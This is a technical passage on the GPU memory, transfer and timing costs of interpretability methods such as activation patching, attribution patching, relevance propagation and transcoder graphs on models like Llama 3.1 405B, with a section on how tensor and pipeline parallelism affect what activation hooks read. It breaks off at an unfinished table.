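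| | Stored per token | T over PCIe | F at 400 trillion operations per second | T ÷ F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 43.9 MB | 0.69 ms | 2.03 ms | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23.1 MB | 0.36 ms | 0.19 ms | 1.95 |

Llama passes both tests, while DeepSeek-V3 fails both because it stores half as much as Llama but does only an eleventh of the computation. With a short prompt, however, each expert receives few tokens and the GPUs run inefficiently, so F may be several times longer in practice and offloading may still be the better choice. The researcher should measure F before deciding.

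NVIDIA's GB200 systems have a much faster link, with 450 GB/s each way. NVIDIA's *Reducing High-Bandwidth Memory Bottlenecks in JAX-Based LLM Training with Host Offloading* reports training tests on 128 GB200 GPUs. For DeepSeek-V3, offloading was 57% faster than recomputation when transfers overlapped with computation, and 6% slower when the overlap optimizations were off. The faster version used 165 GiB of GPU memory, compared with 151 GiB for recomputation, because it needed buffers for data in transit. For Llama 3.1 405B, offloading only the queries, keys and values raised speed by 2.9% and left peak GPU memory almost unchanged.

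PyTorch's built-in tool, `save_on_cpu`, is convenient, but in the published code for an earlier version, its copies to the CPU lack the setting that would let them overlap with computation. It also copies every tensor saved for the backward pass. A frozen linear layer saves its weights, so using the tool on all of Llama would copy 812 GB of weights along with the activations. NVIDIA's offloading software is designed to detect weights and skip them.

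Wrapping `save_on_cpu` around layers that are already checkpointed should avoid the second weakness, because it then moves only those layers' inputs. For Llama, these inputs take 4.1 MB per token and 0.06 ms per token to transfer over PCIe, which is short even without overlap. GPU memory then has to hold little more than the layer being rerun. This combination suits very long prompts, but the layers have to be rerun again, which brings back the problems with hooks.

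A capture hook that keeps a reference to an activation on the GPU can also cancel the saving from offloading, because the GPU memory stays allocated after the activation is copied to the CPU. The hook can avoid this by saving its own copy in CPU memory or keeping only the few positions the experiment needs.

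## What each attribution method has to keep in memory

On Llama 3.1 405B with a 2,048-token prompt, activation patching needs about 1 GB of memory beyond the weights. Most gradient methods need about 90 GB, or about 9 GB with activation checkpointing, but take far fewer passes. The running times below assume 0.52 seconds per forward pass, the estimate for eight H200s at about 40% of peak speed.

### Activation patching

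**effect of a site = *s*(run with h′ at that site) − *s*(ordinary run)**

A site is any part of the model whose value the researcher replaces, at one token or at all of them. The experiment takes one run on the donor prompt, one ordinary run, and one more run for each site. The donor values are the only activations that need to be stored, and they can stay in CPU memory until a run uses them.

The number of runs depends on how finely the researcher divides the model.

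| What each run patches in Llama 3.1 405B | Sites | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| One attention or feed-forward block, all tokens | 252 | 2 minutes |
| One attention head, all tokens | 16,128 | 2.3 hours |
| The residual stream at one layer and token | 258,048 | 37 hours |
| One attention head at one token | 33 million | 199 days |
| One neuron at one token | 13.7 billion | 226 years |

Each run can start at the patched layer and token, using the ordinary run's KV cache (1.06 GB) and the residual stream entering that layer (67 MB). This cuts the average computation to about a quarter of a full run, although GPUs work less efficiently on short pieces of a sequence.

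Nanda's *Attribution Patching* mentions another shortcut, which is to patch each head at all tokens together, then split only the important heads by token. But opposite effects within a group can cancel, so a group that seems unimportant may contain sites that matter.

### Attribution patching

**estimated effect = (h′ − h) · ∂*s*/∂h**

Nanda introduced this method to avoid the separate runs. It takes two forward passes and one backward pass:

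1. Run the donor prompt without gradient tracking and save **h**′ at every site. For the residual stream after every layer, this takes 8.5 GB.
2. Run the main prompt with gradient tracking. The stored activations take 90 GB, or 9.2 GB with a checkpoint at every layer. These include **h**, so the hook doesn't have to copy it.
3. Run the backward pass. Each layer's gradient takes 67 MB and arrives separately, starting with the last layer.

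On Llama this takes about two seconds, compared with 37 hours for patching the same 258,048 sites one by one.

A simple program saves the donor values, the main prompt's values and the gradients for every layer, then multiplies them at the end. A hook on the backward pass can instead compute each layer's scores as soon as its gradient arrives, then discard the gradient. This reduces the memory needed for stored gradients from 8.5 GB for all 126 layers to 67 MB for one layer at a time.

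| What stays on the GPU | Peak with all activations stored | Peak with a checkpoint at every layer |
|---|---|---|
| Donor values, own values and gradients for every layer | 98 GB | 26 GB |
| The same, but with each gradient scored and discarded | 98 GB | 18 GB |
| Gradients scored and discarded, donor values in CPU memory | 90 GB | 9 GB |

Without checkpointing, discarding the gradients doesn't lower the peak. The backward pass frees 0.71 GB of stored activations per layer, and a saved gradient adds only 67 MB, so memory use peaks before any gradients accumulate. With checkpointing, the gradients make up a third of the total.

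The following hook produces the last row of the table. It assumes the module returns a single tensor, and it uses the `rerun` flag from the checkpointing example so that the rerun doesn't register the scoring function again.

```python
scores = {}

def hook(module, inputs, output):
    if not rerun:
        h = output.detach()              # a reference, not a copy
        def score_layer(g):
            d = donor[module].to(g.device).float() - h.float()
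            scores[module] = (d * g.float()).sum(-1).cpu()
        output.register_hook(score_layer)
```

Converting to fp32 briefly takes up to 0.7 GB per layer. This happens before the software reruns the layer, so it barely raises peak memory use.

Neurons need one more step because each neuron has a separate score at each token. These 13.7 billion scores take 27.5 GB in bf16, as much as the gradients they replace, so the hook has to keep only the largest scores or sum them over the tokens. Summing reduces them to 27 MB in fp32 but lets positive and negative effects cancel. A frozen model also doesn't store the neurons' values for the backward pass, so keeping them to compute the scores takes another 27.5 GB.

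### What it costs to correct the estimate

Nanda found that the approximation is decent for small activations, such as one head's output, but bad for large ones, such as the residual stream. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two situations in which it misses important sites and proposed a correction for each.

A gradient-based estimate can miss the effect of a patch when attention is saturated. If a head already gives nearly all its weight to one token, a small change to a query or key has almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero, but a full patch can still move the attention elsewhere. The correction recomputes the attention weights with the donor's queries or keys and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. Correcting all heads takes less computation than two forward passes. Each Llama layer needs the original attention weights, the recomputed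 ones and the gradient with respect to the attention weights, at 1.07 GB each in bf16. Processing one layer at a time adds 3.2 GB, while keeping all three for every layer would take 406 GB.

The other problem is cancellation. A site may affect the output directly and also through later layers, with opposite signs. If the two effects nearly cancel, a small error in either can make the estimate far too low. The correction, called GradDrop, sets the gradient through one layer to zero, repeats this for every layer, and averages the absolute estimates. On Llama it takes 126 more backward passes from the same stored activations, so the 90 GB has to stay in memory until the last pass finishes. With checkpointing, each pass also reruns the layers.

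Second derivatives can also improve the estimate. On a task in which GPT-2 compares numbers, *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) reports that a five-step second-order correction found 83.2% of the five most important heads, up from 70.1%. The correction differentiates the gradient, which should at least double the stored activations, to 180 GB or more for Llama without checkpointing. Fused attention software often can't compute second derivatives, and switching to unfused attention would add at least 135 GB.

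Correcting the estimates with a few exact patches takes less memory, because the patches need only forward passes. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) uses the fact that many errors within a prompt have the same sign. It patches a small representative sample, takes the median error, and shifts all the unmeasured estimates by that amount. The remaining patches go to the sites with the largest estimates. On Gemma-2-9B this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same time only to patch the sites with the largest estimates. The paper used 256 patches per layer, which on Llama would take about 32,000 runs, or 4.7 hours.

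### Gradients miss changes of expert

In a mixture-of-experts model, gradients also miss the effect of a patch that makes later routers pick different experts. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters in Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma4-26B by replacing experts at up to three layers and comparing the real change in the answer scores with gradient-based predictions.

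A predictor that used first and second derivatives at five points had an average error of 0.0553 on Qwen. Holding the later routers' choices fixed reduced the error to 0.00025, while the effects kept 91% of their average size. Almost all of the error therefore came from changes in which experts the routers chose. Using 20 points instead of five made practically no difference on Qwen.

Xu and colleagues also built a predictor that estimates these changes. It reduced the error by 60% to 63% on Qwen and by 22% to 47% on Gemma, but their current implementation takes more compute than running the patches. Direct patching is therefore the better choice for researchers who need accurate effects from an MoE model. DeepSeek-V3 has about 125,000 layer-token combinations at this prompt length, and patching all of them would take under two hours at the speed assumed for Llama. Experts run less efficiently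 on short prompts, so several hours is more realistic.

### Edge attribution

**score of the edge from u to v = (**u**′ − **u**) · ∂*s*/∂(input of v)**

Edge attribution extends attribution patching from scoring components to scoring the connections between them. The score for the edge from component u to component v is how much u's output affects the result through its direct contribution to v's input. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) showed that two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every edge.

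If the components are attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and each head's query, key and value inputs count separately, Llama has 147 million edges. Their scores, summed over the tokens, take only 0.6 GB in fp32, but they are computed from each head's output at full residual width, which takes 1,082 GB over all layers. They also require a separate gradient for each query, key and value head, whereas an ordinary backward pass adds the gradients from all heads into one vector per token. These separate gradients take another 1,218 GB.

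The program can avoid this by keeping both sides in the heads' own space, where each vector has 128 entries:

1. Save the differences in the heads' outputs and in the feed-forward outputs, 17 GB in total.
2. During the backward pass, save the gradients for the queries, keys and values and for the feed-forward inputs, 18 GB in total.
3. For one pair of layers at a time, expand the head vectors to full width, compute the scores for that pair, and discard the expanded vectors.

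An expanded pair of layers takes 18 GB, so the peak in this phase is 53 GB. Processing 256 tokens at a time lowers the peak to 37 GB. The expansion and the dot products take about as many operations as 11 forward passes.

### Integrated gradients

**estimated effect = (h′ − h) · average of ∂*s*/∂h at m points between the two prompts**

Averaging the gradient over several points helps when the gradient at one end is misleading, as it is when attention is saturated. The common version mixes the two prompts' token vectors in m different proportions and runs each mixture through the model. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (Lasy, Knees and Woltran, 2025) used five points to score edges in GPT-Neo, a 125-million-parameter model.

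Five points take five forward and five backward passes, in addition to the two forward passes that compute **h** and **h**′. Peak memory is the same as for attribution patching if the program finishes each backward pass before starting the next forward pass. The difference **h**′ − **h** is the same at every point, so the hook can add each point's result to a running score without saving any gradients.

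Two common shortcuts raise peak memory. Putting all five mixtures in one batch stores five sets of activations, or 449 GB. Summing the five output scores and calling `backward()` once has the same effect, because PyTorch has to keep all five graphs until that call.

Some versions mix the activations at a chosen layer instead of the token vectors. Each layer then needs its own set of points, so using ten points for each of Llama's 126 layers would take 1,260 forward and backward passes.

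Mask learning trains the scores. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) gives each component a weight that mixes its own value with the donor's, then adjusts the weights so that the most important components preserve the model's answer. The paper proves that a single training step gives, on average, a form of integrated gradients. The method came first on a public benchmark for locating circuits, scoring 5.6 against 1.95 for the next entry, on models of up to 8 billion parameters. Some of the paper's tests used 5,000 training steps, which would take about 2.2 hours on Llama 405B with a new pair of prompts at each step. Peak memory would be close to the 98 GB for attribution patching with donor values on the GPU, because the backward pass needs the difference between the two values at every masked site.

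### Relevance propagation

**estimated effect = (h′ − h) · modified gradient**

Relevance propagation changes the rules of the backward pass so that one pass gives a more reliable estimate. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) used a version called RelP on Llama 3.1 8B. RelP treats parts of each nonlinear operation as constants, which also changes what the forward pass has to store.

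| Operation | Modified rule | Stored for Llama 405B, ordinary gradient | Stored with fused code, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization | The divisor is constant | 16.9 GB | Almost nothing |
| Attention | The attention weights are constant | 18.0 GB | 9.0 GB |
| SiLU | The factor σ(x) is constant | 27.5 GB | 27.5 GB |
| Gated product | Each factor gets half the gradient | 27.5 GB | 27.5 GB |
| **Total** | | **89.8 GB** | **64.0 GB** |

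Reaching 64 GB would require an attention kernel written for these rules. Existing fused kernels compute exactly the gradient RelP needs for the values if the researcher detaches the queries and keys before the attention operation. They still save the values and the output, which brings the total to 73 GB.

A straightforward PyTorch version can need much more memory than the fused one. If it computes the attention weights as an ordinary tensor and detaches them, those weights take up 135 GB. Detaching σ(x) also adds a third expanded vector to the feed-forward block, bringing the total to 218 GB. With checkpointing, this difference is unimportant because only one layer's values are in memory at a time. The fused version then peaks at 9 GB and the straightforward one at 10 GB.

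*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang et al., 2026) applied a related set of rules to much longer prompts to find why a model had preferred a wrong token to a correct one. The tasks averaged 12,374 tokens, and limited computing resources restricted the study to models below 8 billion parameters. An ordinary gradient run on Llama 405B at that average length would store 543 GB, or 55 GB with checkpointing.

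### Attribution graphs with transcoders

Researchers often want to know which concepts influence one another, and a single neuron can respond to many unrelated ones. A transcoder is a wide, sparse network that imitates a feed-forward block. Its encoder turns the block's input into a large set of features, of which only a few are active at a time, and its decoder turns those features into an approximation of the block's output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used transcoders to draw graphs of how features influence one another and the output:

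**edge from feature a to feature b = activation of a × (decoder vector of a) · J(encoder vector of b)**

Here J is a backward pass from b's layer to a's layer that treats attention weights, normalization divisors and feed-forward outputs as constants. One backward pass gives all the edges into b, so the researcher runs one pass for each feature traced.

The transcoders can take more memory than the model. With 131,072 features per layer, eight times the width of the residual stream, the encoder and decoder for one Llama layer each take 4.3 GB in bf16. The full set for 126 layers takes 1,082 GB, compared with 812 GB for the model. Transcoders often have four times as many features, which would bring the set to 4.3 TB.

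Ameisen and colleagues preferred cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature has a separate decoder vector for its own layer and every later one. These give simpler graphs, but a 126-layer model needs 8,001 decoder matrices instead of 126. With 131,072 features per layer, those matrices would take 34 TB.

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source program that avoids holding all of this in memory at once. By default, the program leaves the decoders on disk and loads them only when needed, so its memory use stays close to that of the model alone. The paper recommends at least 15 GB of GPU memory for a 2-billion-parameter model and up to 40 GB for larger ones.

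The same approach would help with Llama. The program could load one encoder at a time, find the active features, and fetch only their vectors. Ameisen and colleagues report around a hundred active features per token, which would be about 205,000 for a 2,048-token prompt. The encoder and decoder vectors for these features would take 13 GB with ordinary transcoders. With cross-layer transcoders, the decoder vectors alone would take 426 GB.

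Prompt length then causes two further problems:

- The table of edges grows with the square of the number of features. For 205,000 features it would take 168 GB in fp32. The default limit in PyPI's *circuit-tracer*, a later release of the program, is 7,500 features, which need only 0.2 GB.
- Each feature needs its own backward pass. The program packs up to 256 of them into one batch by default, which reduces 7,500 passes to 30. If the software does this by repeating the prompt, it also repeats the stored activations. With frozen feed-forward blocks and fused attention, these take 18 GB per copy of a 2,048-token prompt on Llama, so 256 copies would need 4.6 TB. For a 20-token prompt, 256 copies need 45 GB.

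All the backward passes use the same forward values, so the values don't have to be copied for each pass. PyTorch's `torch.autograd.grad` can send many gradients through one graph with `is_grads_batched=True`, although not every fused operation supports this. The gradients still take up an additional 17 GB per layer for 256 targets at 2,048 tokens.

Someone must first train the transcoders. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports that a cross-layer transcoder with 65,536 features per layer for Llama 3.2 1B took 17 hours to train on eight H100s. Ameisen and colleagues estimate 3,844 H100 hours for a 9-billion-parameter model. For Llama 405B, training an ordinary transcoder of the size given earlier at 16 bytes per parameter would take 69 GB per layer, not counting the activations it trains on.

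### Circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues showed that a researcher may not need transcoders. They used the values just before a feed-forward block's down projection as its neurons, which made circuits about 100 times smaller than in earlier comparisons that used the block's outputs. With RelP as the attribution method, about 200 of these neurons accounted for nearly all of Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement. The researchers also found neurons for the intermediate step in questions such as "What is the capital of the state that contains Dallas?", a result that had previously relied on transcoders.

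For Llama 405B, using neurons instead of transcoders would replace at least 1 TB of transcoders with 27.5 GB of neuron values at 2,048 tokens. It would also remove the need to train an extra network and avoid the error that arises when transcoder features fail to reproduce part of the model's computation. Nobody has shown that circuits stay this small in models above 100 billion parameters, and the evidence so far comes mainly from short prompts with a fixed pattern.

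### The largest models in published work

Little published work applies gradient attribution to models with more than 100 billion parameters. The clearest large examples stop at 65 to 70 billion:

- Inseq's *Attributing Distributed LLMs with Petals* multiplies the token vectors of LLaMA 65B by their gradients, with the model spread over computers on the internet. The tutorial names BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, as another possibility but shows no run on it.
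- *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) compares several methods on Llama 3.1 70B, including integrated gradients. All of them score the input tokens, not internal components.

Work on internal components has used smaller models. Zhang, Zheng and Wang studied models of up to 32 billion parameters, Xu and colleagues up to 35 billion, and Hanna and colleagues up to 14 billion. The later *circuit-tracer* release lists transcoders for models of up to 27 billion. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) scored edges in Llama 3.1 8B with integrated gradients on one 80 GB GPU, but couldn't run a more demanding method at that size. Ameisen and colleagues also traced Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose size Anthropic has not published.

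Researchers can request gradients on larger models through the public service that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built, which hosts very large Llama models. But published experiments at this size tend to use only forward passes. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, for example, tested four layers at a range of strengths over 400 trials, which apparently needed no gradients. The memory figures for Llama 405B in this comparison are therefore calculations, and no published run seems to have confirmed them.

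### Choosing between patching and gradients

The table shows the peak GPU memory each method uses beyond the weights for Llama 405B at 2,048 tokens, when operations are fused and donor values stay in CPU memory until the program needs them.

| Method | Passes | All activations stored | Checkpoint at every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 2 forward, then 1 per site | About 1 GB | Not needed |
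| Attribution patching | 2 forward, 1 backward | 90 GB | 9 GB |
| Attribution patching with GradDrop | 2 forward, 127 backward | 90 GB | 9 GB |
| Edge attribution | 2 forward, 1 backward, then scoring | 90 GB | 53 GB |
| Integrated gradients, 5 points | 7 forward, 5 backward | 90 GB | 9 GB |
| Relevance propagation (RelP) | 2 forward, 1 backward | 73 GB | 9 GB |
| Transcoder graph | 1 forward, 1 backward per traced feature | 18 GB per copy of the prompt, plus transcoders | Depends on the batch |

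The first step is to estimate how long direct patching would take by multiplying the number of sites by the time for one forward pass. On Llama, a thousand sites take about nine minutes. If the time is acceptable, direct patching is the better choice because it measures the effect instead of estimating it, and it works on any setup that can run the model with hooks.

If there are too many sites to patch, gradients can narrow them down. Kramár and colleagues recommend patching the sites in order of their estimated effect, which removes false positives. To look for important sites that the estimates missed, they also patch random groups of the remaining ones. Both checks use only forward passes, so they need no more memory than the model already takes. For MoE models the list of sites to patch should be longer, because patching a site with a small gradient can still have a large effect if it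 changes which expert is used.

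## Splitting the model across GPUs with tensor and pipeline parallelism

The memory figures for attribution are totals for the whole model, but a run fails as soon as any one GPU runs out of memory. On eight GPUs, the 90 GB of stored activations for Llama 3.1 405B can take up 11 GB or 26 GB on each GPU, depending on how the software splits the model. The split also determines what a hook can read. At some points it reads the complete activation, at others only some of the heads or neurons, and in a few places a partial sum that has the right shape but the wrong values.

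Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside each layer, so all GPUs work on the same tokens at the same time. Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU or node a consecutive block of whole layers. Runs on several nodes often combine the two.

### One layer on eight GPUs

Most current software uses a form of tensor parallelism that vLLM (2025) traces to Megatron-LM, a training program from 2019. The feed-forward block is the easiest place to follow it. Each GPU holds the parts of the two expanding matrices that compute 6,656 of Llama's 53,248 neurons, and the part of the down projection that reads those neurons. If *U*ᵢ stands for GPU i's part of the expanding matrices, *D*ᵢ for its part of the down projection and f for SiLU and the gate, the block's output is:

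**y** = *D*₁f(*U*₁**x**) + *D*₂f(*U*₂**x**) + … + *D*₈f(*U*₈**x**)

Each GPU computes one of the eight terms. An all-reduce operation then adds the terms and gives every GPU the total. Programmers call the first split "by column" (each GPU computes some of the outputs from the whole input) and the second "by row" (each GPU uses some of the inputs). The column split comes first because splitting the expanding matrices by row would require another all-reduce before the nonlinear step, since SiLU of a sum differs from the sum of the SiLUs.

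In the attention block, each GPU has 16 query heads and the one key-value head they share. It runs attention for those heads and multiplies the result by its part of the output matrix. An all-reduce then sums the eight GPUs' results. That makes two all-reduces per layer, or 252 in a forward pass. Between blocks, every GPU keeps a full copy of the residual stream and repeats the normalization on it.

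Software often splits the vocabulary across GPUs too. The AWS Neuron documentation for Amazon's AI chips describes this for the input vectors. If the software also splits Llama's output matrix this way, each of eight GPUs computes logits for 16,032 of the 128,256 vocabulary entries. The logits for "lie" and "truth" may then be on different GPUs, in which case the program has to gather them before subtracting one from the other.

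### What a hook reads at each point

| Place in a Llama layer | Activation on each GPU | Gradient on each GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | All 16,384 entries | Complete |
| Normalized vector entering a block's matrices | All 16,384 entries | Partial sum |
| Queries and attention output | 16 of 128 heads | Complete for those heads |
| Keys and values | 1 of 8 heads | Complete for that head |
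| Feed-forward neurons | 6,656 of 53,248 | Complete for those neurons |
| A block's output before the all-reduce | Partial sum, 16,384 entries wide | Complete |
| A block's output after the all-reduce | All 16,384 entries | Complete |

Missing heads or neurons are easy to notice because the tensor is narrower than expected, but a partial sum has the same shape as the total. A hook on the down projection reads the total if the software runs the all-reduce inside that module, and a partial sum otherwise. The researcher can check by sending GPU 0's tensor to the other GPUs and comparing it with theirs. If the values match on every GPU, the hook is reading the total.

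vLLM has a separate trap. Its Llama layers return the latest block's output and the residual stream as two tensors, which the next layer adds together. A hook that saves only the first tensor misses most of the residual stream.

Edits to a complete activation have to run on every GPU. If GPU 0 alone adds a steering vector to the residual stream, only that GPU's 16 heads and 6,656 neurons receive it. The GPUs' copies of the residual stream then differ for the rest of the run, and the program raises no error. For the same reason, a hook that adds random noise to the residual stream has to add the same noise on every GPU. Adding **v** to a partial sum on all eight GPUs, however, adds 8**v** to the total.

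Capturing the residual stream on every GPU stores the same 8.5 GB eight times. Saving it only on GPU 0 avoids the duplicates but makes GPU 0 the first to run out of memory. If each GPU saves a different eighth of the layers, the capture takes about 1.1 GB per GPU. Heads and neurons are already split across the GPUs, so each GPU saves its own.

Some experiments need the separate pieces together, for example to apply one function to all heads. Choi, Asif and colleagues (2023), in *FlexModel*, describe an early tool that does this automatically. Its hooks gather the pieces, run the researcher's function once on the full tensor, and send the edited pieces back, in both forward and backward passes. The paper measures the cost on a test model of 32 linear layers, split across four A100s, with a hook on every layer:

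| Setup | Time per step |
|---|---|
| No hooks | 0.12 s |
| Hooks that gather the pieces | 0.40 s |
| The same, with copies to pinned CPU memory | 2.63 s |
| The same, with copies to ordinary CPU memory | 6.07 s |

The copies to the CPU therefore take far longer than the gathering, and Goodfire designed its staging buffer to avoid this delay. In a hook written by hand, all GPUs must call the gather operation. If only GPU 0 calls it, the program hangs.

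### The same layer in the backward pass

Every GPU starts a block's backward pass with the complete gradient for the block's output, ∂*s*/∂**y**. From this it can compute the gradients for its own heads or neurons without communicating. The gradient for the block's input is a sum over the GPUs:

∂*s*/∂**x** = *J*₁ᵀ(∂*s*/∂**y**) + *J*₂ᵀ(∂*s*/∂**y**) + … + *J*₈ᵀ(∂*s*/∂**y**)

Here *J*ᵢ is the derivative of GPU i's term. Each GPU computes one product, and an all-reduce adds the products. Korthikanti and colleagues describe the two communication steps as conjugates. The step at a block's output adds the GPUs' results in the forward pass and does nothing in the backward pass, while the step at its input does the reverse. A gradient hook just inside the block's input therefore gets a partial sum, although the activation there is complete.

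Attribution scores for heads and neurons need no extra communication, because each GPU multiplies its own differences **h**′ − **h** by its own gradients. Every GPU would get the same scores for the residual stream, so only one needs to compute them.

Mistakes in this code are hard to spot because the gradients still look plausible. NVIDIA's *Release notes* for its PyTorch training software list recent fixes to the synchronization of tensor-parallel copies and to the gradients of a loss computed in parallel. A good test is to run the same experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, once on a single GPU and once split across eight. The small model also has eight key-value heads, so the software splits it the same way.

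### Stored activations on each GPU

Tensor parallelism divides the activations inside the blocks but copies those between them. For training, with t GPUs and the same symbols as in the single-GPU formula, Korthikanti and colleagues give:

**stored bytes per layer per GPU = sbh(10 + 24/t + 5as/(ht))**

The 10 covers what each GPU keeps in full: the inputs to the two normalizations, their outputs and two dropout masks. Sequence parallelism removes these copies. It divides the work between the blocks by token position, so that with 2,048 tokens on eight GPUs, each one normalizes 256 of them. Everything then shrinks with t:

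**stored bytes per layer per GPU = (sbh/t)(34 + 5as/h)**

An all-gather joins the token slices before each block. After the block, a reduce-scatter adds the partial results and gives each GPU its own slice of the total. Together these two operations move as much data as one all-reduce, so sequence parallelism needs no extra bandwidth. In the paper's test on one layer of a 22-billion-parameter model, sequence parallelism made the forward pass 6% faster because the GPUs no longer repeat the normalizations.

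With frozen weights, only the two normalization inputs remain as copies. For a Llama layer with fused operations, the formulas become:

- tensor parallelism alone: **sb(4h + (4h + 4kd + 4f)/t)**
- with sequence parallelism: **sb(8h + 4kd + 4f)/t**

| GPUs | Tensor parallelism alone | With sequence parallelism |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35.1 GB per GPU | 22.5 GB per GPU |
| 8 | 26.0 GB per GPU | 11.2 GB per GPU |
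| 16 | 21.5 GB per GPU | 5.7 GB per GPU |

Without sequence parallelism, the figure never falls below 16.9 GB, however many GPUs the researcher adds. The same copying also increases the memory needed for activation checkpointing. Each GPU stores all 8.5 GB of layer inputs, instead of the 1.1 GB it would store if it kept only its own slice of the tokens.

Sequence parallelism suits attribution slightly better than training. In Korthikanti et al.'s method, the GPUs gather the activation slices a second time during the backward pass to compute weight gradients. With frozen weights, the software can skip this second gather.

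Splitting the sequence across GPUs makes hooks on the residual stream harder to write. A hook that reads `output[:, -1, :]` gets the last token of each GPU's slice (tokens 256, 512 and so on if each slice has 256 tokens), and only the last GPU returns the last token of the prompt. An edit at one token has to run on the GPU that holds that token.

Mixture-of-experts models can use expert parallelism, which places whole experts on each GPU, such as 32 of the 256 in each of DeepSeek-V3's MoE layers. The software sends each token to the GPUs that hold its experts and then returns the results, so a hook on an expert runs on one GPU and receives only the tokens routed to that expert. Expert parallelism can also save memory in the backward pass. With even routing, each of the eight GPUs stores about 1.7 GB of the 13.6 GB of routed outputs. If the software instead splits every expert into eight pieces,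 each piece produces a partial output of full width, and every GPU can end up storing all 13.6 GB.

### Keys, values and latent caches

Tensor parallelism divides the KV cache by head. *Distributed Execution, Parallelism & KV Cache Transfer*, a walkthrough of vLLM's source code, describes how vLLM splits the query, key and value heads separately. Llama has eight key-value heads, so on eight GPUs each one holds an eighth of the cache. On 16 GPUs, the 16 query heads that share a key-value head are spread over two GPUs, and both need its keys and values. Each GPU still holds an eighth:

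**cache per GPU = whole cache ÷ the smaller of t and the number of key-value heads**

At 131,072 tokens, that is 8.5 GB per GPU with either 8 or 16 GPUs. During backpropagation, each copy receives the gradient from only half of the query heads that use it, so the complete gradient is the sum of the two copies' gradients.

DeepSeek-V3's latent cache can't be split by attention head. A GPU that computes only 16 heads still needs the whole latent vector, so ordinary tensor parallelism puts the full cache on every GPU. One copy of the cache is about a seventh the size of Llama's full cache, but when each model is split across eight GPUs, DeepSeek-V3 uses slightly more cache memory per GPU, at 70,272 bytes per token compared with Llama's 64,512. Some inference engines avoid the copies by giving each GPU different prompts during attention, so a hook on GPU 0 then reads only that GPU's prompts.

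### Giving each GPU whole layers

Placing whole layers on each GPU avoids all of these complications. Hugging Face's Transformers library does this when the researcher loads a model with `device_map="auto"`. With Llama on eight GPUs, each one gets 15 or 16 of the 126 layers, runs them, and passes the residual stream to the next GPU. One Python program controls all the GPUs, and every hook gets the complete activation, as on a single GPU. The main difference is that values from different layers may be on different GPUs, so the code has to move them to the same GPU before combining them.

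This layout copies no activations either. A GPU with 16 layers stores 11.4 GB for the backward pass, about the same as with tensor and sequence parallelism.

This approach is slower because only one GPU works at a time. If each GPU runs as fast as in the earlier estimates, a forward pass takes about 4.2 seconds instead of 0.52. Attribution patching then takes about 12 seconds per prompt, which is often acceptable. Patching 1,000 sites one by one takes 70 minutes instead of 9.

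Pipeline parallelism uses the same layout but sends several batches through, so the first stage can start on the second batch while the next stage works on the first. With p stages and n batches of equal size, a forward pass takes n + p − 1 steps, and each stage is busy for n of them. With three stages, each stage is busy 83% of the time for ten batches and 33% for a single batch.

Having several batches in flight costs memory in the backward pass, and the first stage needs the most. In the common schedule that Korthikanti and colleagues analyse, the first stage starts p batches before the first gradient returns to it. It holds L/p layers for each, which adds up to L layers of stored activations however many stages there are. For Llama on three nodes with 42 layers each, and one 2,048-token prompt per batch, the nodes hold:

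| Node | Prompts in flight | Stored activations |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 90 GB |
| Second | 2 | 60 GB |
| Third | 1 | 30 GB |

Running one prompt at a time reduces this to 30 GB on every node. If the experiment needs gradients only from layer 43 onward, the first node stores no activations for the backward pass.

### What travels between GPUs

Red Hat's *Distributed inference with vLLM* (2025) advises using tensor parallelism only over fast connections such as NVLink or InfiniBand. Tensor parallelism needs them because it sends so much data. For Llama with a 2,048-token prompt, each all-reduce works on 67 MB, and with the usual ring method each of eight GPUs sends 117 MB. Each GPU therefore sends 29.6 GB over the 252 all-reduces in one forward pass. Pipeline parallelism sends the 67 MB residual stream once at each boundary between stages, and a gradient of the same size in the backward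 pass.

| Connection, one way | Tensor parallelism, whole forward pass | Pipeline parallelism, one boundary |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink on an H200, 450 GB/s | 0.07 s | 0.15 ms |
| PCIe Gen5, 64 GB/s | 0.46 s | 1 ms |
| 200 Gb/s network, 25 GB/s | 1.2 s | 2.7 ms |
| 10 Gb/s Ethernet, 1.25 GB/s | 24 s | 54 ms |

These times assume that the connection runs at full speed. The computation itself takes about 0.52 seconds. During generation, each message contains only one token's vector per prompt, so the delay in starting each transfer matters more than bandwidth.

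Models with more than one residual stream send more across each boundary. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's four streams take 117 MB for the same prompt. Kimi K3 must also send the outputs of earlier layer groups across boundaries late in the model.

### Reading and steering with vLLM-Lens

The UK AI Security Institute built *vLLM-lens*, a plugin that captures and edits activations inside vLLM and supports tensor and pipeline parallelism across nodes. After the all-reduce, every GPU in a tensor-parallel group has the same copy of the residual stream, so the plugin captures it on one GPU but applies steering vectors on all of them. It then losslessly compresses the captured activations and keeps them in CPU memory.

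Like SGLang, vLLM mixes tokens from unrelated requests in one forward pass. The plugin reads vLLM's record of where each request begins and applies each edit only to the request it belongs to. A researcher can therefore steer one prompt, probe another and leave a third unchanged in the same batch.

The institute's developers timed three lie-detection probes on 371 samples, using nodes with four H100s each:

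| Model | Parameters | Nodes | Pipeline stages | GPUs per stage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
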